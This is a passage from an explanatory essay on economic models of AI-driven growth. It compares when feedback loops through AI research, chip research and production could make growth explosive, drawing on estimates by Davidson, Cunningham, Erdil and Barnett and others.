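| $15,000 | 30% | 38% | 60% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 190% | 300% |

At $15,000, a saving rate of 20% is enough for explosive growth without depreciation, and the world already invests about a quarter of its output. But if AI workers and equipment lose 30% of their value each year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached. At 25% saving, the same depreciation would cut growth from 38% to about 8%. GATE uses a 30% depreciation rate for chips, but buildings last much longer, so the overall rate is probably between zero and 30%.

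The cost of an AI worker is the weakest estimate in the calculation. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, growth at ordinary saving rates is fast but far from explosive. If cheaper chips halve the cost, the required saving rate falls from 20% to 12%. Robots could matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out but mention that an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be 83%. That figure is too pessimistic, because much work needs no robot and one robot can cover several shifts, but it shows how much the result depends on AI workers doing office work.

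They also hold the price of chips constant, although buyers trying to employ billions of AI workers would push it up. They estimate that all the computing hardware that existed in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. In the model, growth is only slightly lower if AI workers arrive a few years after buyers pay for them.

### The condition with research included

In their 2026 paper on automating AI research, Davidson and colleagues combine the output loop with the research loop. After calibration, growth is explosive in the growth theorists' sense, with a rate that keeps rising, if

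f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

The f's are the shares of tasks that AI performs in software research (S), chip research (H), research in the rest of the economy (A) and production (Y). The formula follows the three factors of effective compute. Suppose effective compute, and therefore AI labour, rises by 1%.

- Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by f_S per cent, because software has improved roughly in proportion to research effort.
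- FLOP per dollar eventually rises by 5f_H per cent, because chip research has had much higher returns.
- Output, and with it the money spent on compute, rises by 0.53f_A + f_Y per cent.

If these add up to more than 1%, effective compute has returned more than the original increase.

If AI labour did every production task, a 1% increase in it would directly raise output by only 0.6%, because ordinary machines contribute the other 0.4. But the extra output also pays for more ordinary machines, which raise output again, bringing the total to 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 1%. For general research, Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that American productivity rises by 0.32% for each 1% of extra research effort. Dividing by 0.6 to account for the additional machines gives 0.53. This fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion, since fully automating production reaches exactly 1, while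 fully automating general research falls short of it.

| Automated share | Software research | Chip research | General research | Production | Total | Part of total that runs through output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% everywhere | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 20% |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 50% of production, 5% of all research | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 64% |
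| 70% of production, 5% of all research | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 71% |

The first row gives the best-known result, that growth becomes explosive at 13% automation if AI automates every kind of work equally. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. The step from 8% to 13% matters so much because each round of the loop adds to the last, and the sum of all the rounds rises steeply as the loop's total feedback nears 1. They also put the effect of automating a task in chip research at about ten times that of automating one in production, but the coefficients give a factor of five. A factor of ten is closer to the comparison with general research.

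With equal automation, output supplies a fifth of the total, almost the same as its estimated share of extra effective compute in the FTM simulations. Output supplies most of the total only if AI spreads widely through production and hardly at all through research. If no software or chip research were automated, AI would have to perform about 65% of tasks in both production and general research before growth became explosive.

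### When a small push from output matters

In the second row, full automation of software research contributes 1.00, and 5% automation elsewhere brings the total to about 1.33. The two terms that run through output contribute less than 0.08 of that total, which would still be 1.25 without them.

The research coefficients are uncertain enough for that 0.08 to matter. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill collect estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for general problem solvers. After allowing for the computing power that experiments need, they consider anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable. They note that the figure of about 5 for chips counts equipment as well as researchers. If people's thinking makes up 60%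 of the input, the return to thinking alone is about 3. They double this to about 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models, then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. They lower it again because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They give no exact figure for the result, but say it is probably still comfortably above 1.

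With 0.8 for software and 3 for chips, the research terms in the second row add up to 0.95. The output terms raise the total to 1.03, just past the threshold of 1. With 0.5 for software, the total is well below 1 with or without the output terms, and with 1.2 it is above 1 either way. So there is only a fairly narrow range of cases in which output determines whether growth explodes.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate about a 50% chance that software research alone could sustain acceleration after full automation. Adding chip design raises this to 75%, and adding robots that build the chips raises it to 90%. These are rough judgements that set aside regulation and other human obstacles. The last step is much closer to the output loop than to a research loop because it depends on physical production.

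### How fast a loop above the threshold accelerates

A total above 1 doesn't by itself mean that anything happens soon. For a single quantity that feeds its own growth,

years until growth becomes infinite = 1 ÷ (starting growth rate × excess)

Here, the excess is how far above 1% the yearly additions rise when the stock is 1% larger. Growth doubles halfway through this period.

| Starting growth rate (continuous) | Excess of 0.03 | Excess of 0.1 | Excess of 0.3 |
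|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, like the world economy | 1,100 years | 330 years | 110 years |
| 30% a year | 110 years | 33 years | 11 years |
| 110% a year, like algorithmic efficiency tripling | 30 years | 9 years | 3 years |

The totals in the previous table don't convert directly into an excess, because research has its own diminishing returns. Even a strong loop takes a very long time to have dramatic effects if growth starts out slow. This is the main reason to expect software research, where progress is already fast, to accelerate sooner than the economy. Davidson and colleagues also warn that output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback is only just strong enough.

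Growth is much faster in their simulation of the stronger case. With software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, output in the equations becomes infinite within six years, a point called a *singularity*.

Several assumptions make this date too early. The simulated economy invests 25% of its output in computing hardware, an assumption Davidson and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. GATE's planner chooses almost the same share, 24%. For the world economy, 25% would be about $27.5 trillion a year, as much as the world now invests in everything. AI capital spending is now almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing at 68% a year, the recent rate for AI chips, it would take nearly seven years to reach 25%, which is longer than the simulation lasts.

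The investment share doesn't appear in the explosion condition, because investing a smaller fraction of output lowers the amount of compute without changing how strongly compute responds to output. The share therefore affects when an explosion happens more than whether it happens. Investing 0.9% of output instead of 25% means about 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less new hardware for the same output. At the recent pace of 0.65 OOMs a year from better chips and algorithms, making up the difference would take a little over two years. The delay in a full simulation could be longer, since less compute also slows the research.

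The simulation also ignores bottlenecks, which would end the explosion unless new automation arrived fast enough. In the other direction, it holds automation outside software at 5%, although AI that could do all software research would probably automate more.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more basic problem with infinite growth. If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, progress can become extremely fast but can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the improvements are. For that to happen, the time per round has to shrink towards zero. Eighteen four-month training runs, one after another, would fit into six years and could still bring enormous change. The simulated singularity is better understood as a warning that progress may go beyond what the model can describe than as a forecast for year six.

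### Revenue in place of national output

Cunningham and colleagues give a more detailed condition for AI capabilities. Explosive acceleration requires the sum of three channels to exceed 1:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They call this the core loop.
2. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and produces more data.
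3. The extra output also pays for more compute for research, both to run experiments and to run the AI systems that do the research.

The second channel can sustain acceleration even if AI never helps with research. The third connects the output loop to the research loop, because automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas.

For now, Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency has recently taken about three times as much research effort, so they set the return to research at 1. A 1% increase in effective compute raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. With these estimates, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes research more than 15% more productive.

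The best evidence for the actual figure is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9% on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but even that gain implies a core loop strength of only about 0.6. They expect the effect of each point to be rising, so the current effect could be higher than the average.

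In the other two channels, "output" can again mean either GDP or a single developer's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues leave calibrating these channels to later work, but the figures they collect allow a rough upper estimate. Developers' revenue has grown about 3-fold a year, while effective compute in the largest training runs has grown about 15-fold. If better models caused all the revenue growth, 1% more effective compute raised revenue by about 0.4%. If compute also makes up two-thirds of research spending and salaries the rest, the third channel contributes nearly 0.3.

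If AI has raised GDP by 0.5% in four years, while effective compute grew by almost five orders of magnitude, then each 1% increase in effective compute raised GDP by about 0.0005%.

| Channel | Output as one developer's revenue | Output as GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Training compute | 0.4 | 0.0005 |
| Research compute | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Total | About 1.3 | 0.6 |

The difference between the columns is more reliable than the totals. A developer's revenue responds to better models hundreds of times more strongly than GDP does, so the output loop can already be strong for one company while negligible for the economy.

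The total of 1.3 doesn't establish that developers have passed the threshold. Much of the growth in revenue comes from customers who are only now adopting AI, and from developers having more chips to serve them. If better models caused only half of that growth, the total would be 0.9. The estimate also assumes that the developer can buy more chips without raising their price. That is reasonable for a small firm, but not for all the leading developers together when memory makers are sold out. Developers pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend on expected revenue as well as actual revenue.

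A loop through one firm's revenue can't outgrow the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues say developers could "run out of GDP", meaning that productivity grows too slowly to support further increases in AI research spending. Developers would then have to wait for the economy-wide loop, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower than the core loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests five to twenty years for loops outside algorithmic research, compared with a few months for the algorithmic one.

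### AI that improves at research but not at other work

The core loop doesn't require AI to be useful to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms while its broader abilities improve much less. This could happen because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster, whereas it takes longer to judge whether an AI system has managed a building site well, and there may be little data to learn from. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while GDP grew at its usual rate, and the ceiling on training budgets would hardly rise.

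Such an acceleration may also be short. Suppose training consists of two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improves that step until it needs no compute, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts. A new spurt can begin when AI learns to improve the other step.

Algorithms that help more at larger scale, as the transformer did, are another limit. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues set out,

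capability = the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute × training compute

Once algorithmic efficiency exceeds training compute in this formula, further discoveries add nothing until somebody buys more chips. The paper presents the formula as an illustration, but regards the evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs as conclusive. If that continues, research and output are less like alternatives and more like two inputs that limit each other.

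### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. They start with the history of growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research and development and public research each contributed around 0.2 percentage points of this, together roughly a fifth. More equipment per worker explains about half, and the rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

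They also note that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times their estimate for research. Even if research caused all the growth in total factor productivity, a 1% increase in research would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as the same increase in labour.

This part of the argument is consistent with the condition of Davidson and colleagues, in which automating production counts about twice as much as automating general research. The two sides disagree about software and chips, because improvements there increase the supply of AI workers. Research's modest share of past growth is weak evidence about that effect, since there were no AI workers to multiply.

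Erdil and Barnett have a separate argument against rapid acceleration from AI research alone. They would consider it about as likely as not if researchers' ideas were the only input, but researchers also need experiments. Among the kinds of software Erdil and Barnett have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, at about 3- to 4-fold a year each. If ideas and experiments can replace each other only as easily as labour and capital do in American manufacturing, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, the acceleration ends before efficiency has improved tenfold. At the recent pace of 3-fold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years.

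Nobody has a good estimate of that elasticity for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge, as do Cunningham and colleagues. A laboratory might respond to scarce chips by designing experiments that use less compute, and more capable AI might need fewer experiments. The evidence from manufacturing is a reasonable but weak starting point.

They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only six of fourteen tasks in a medical scientist's job, and only one of the five most important, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. By the time AI can handle toxic samples, direct a study and coordinate a team, it should be able to do most other jobs too. This is persuasive for medicine but much less so for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. AI companies also know this work better than any other, pay high salaries for it and need no regulator's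 permission to automate it.

Erdil and Barnett observed that earlier automation of programming had brought only marginal gains to science, but that evidence is now dated. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code merged per engineer each day at Anthropic rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. These changes in how the work is done are too large to call marginal, although more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

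### Whether growth comes before or after very capable AI

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work in several disruptive waves, and to speed up growth, before it can do all of a researcher's job. They also expect most AI progress to come from more computing power, which makes the output loop essential. Growth of 10% or more would appear while people were still needed to develop AI, leaving some time for higher output to pay for larger training runs.

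If the research loop is strong, very capable AI will probably arrive before economic growth speeds up. A developer could automate its own research within months, while hospitals, builders and shops took years to adopt the results. GWP would still be growing by around 3% a year when very capable AI arrived, and the developer would have paid for it out of revenue and investment. A ceiling that assumes fixed growth would then cause almost no error in the forecast, even if explosive growth followed soon after.

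The FTM falls between these views, with explosive growth starting about two years before full automation. Realistic delays in adoption would push more of the growth to after full automation.

Developments up to late 2026 fit the research-first order somewhat better. Engineers at AI companies report large productivity gains, while nine in ten executives surveyed around the start of the year had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. The comparison is imperfect because engineers overestimate their gains and the executives were describing older models. Erdil and Barnett's order would look wrong if each new point of capability began to raise research productivity by more than 15% while GDP growth stayed near 3%. It would look right if AI displaced large numbers of office workers while the gain in research productivity per point stayed around 9%.

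Both views could also be partly right. AI might automate software research first, improve efficiency less than tenfold, and then run short of chips for experiments. AI systems would then be very capable researchers before the economy had changed much, but further progress would depend on how quickly the world could produce more computing power.
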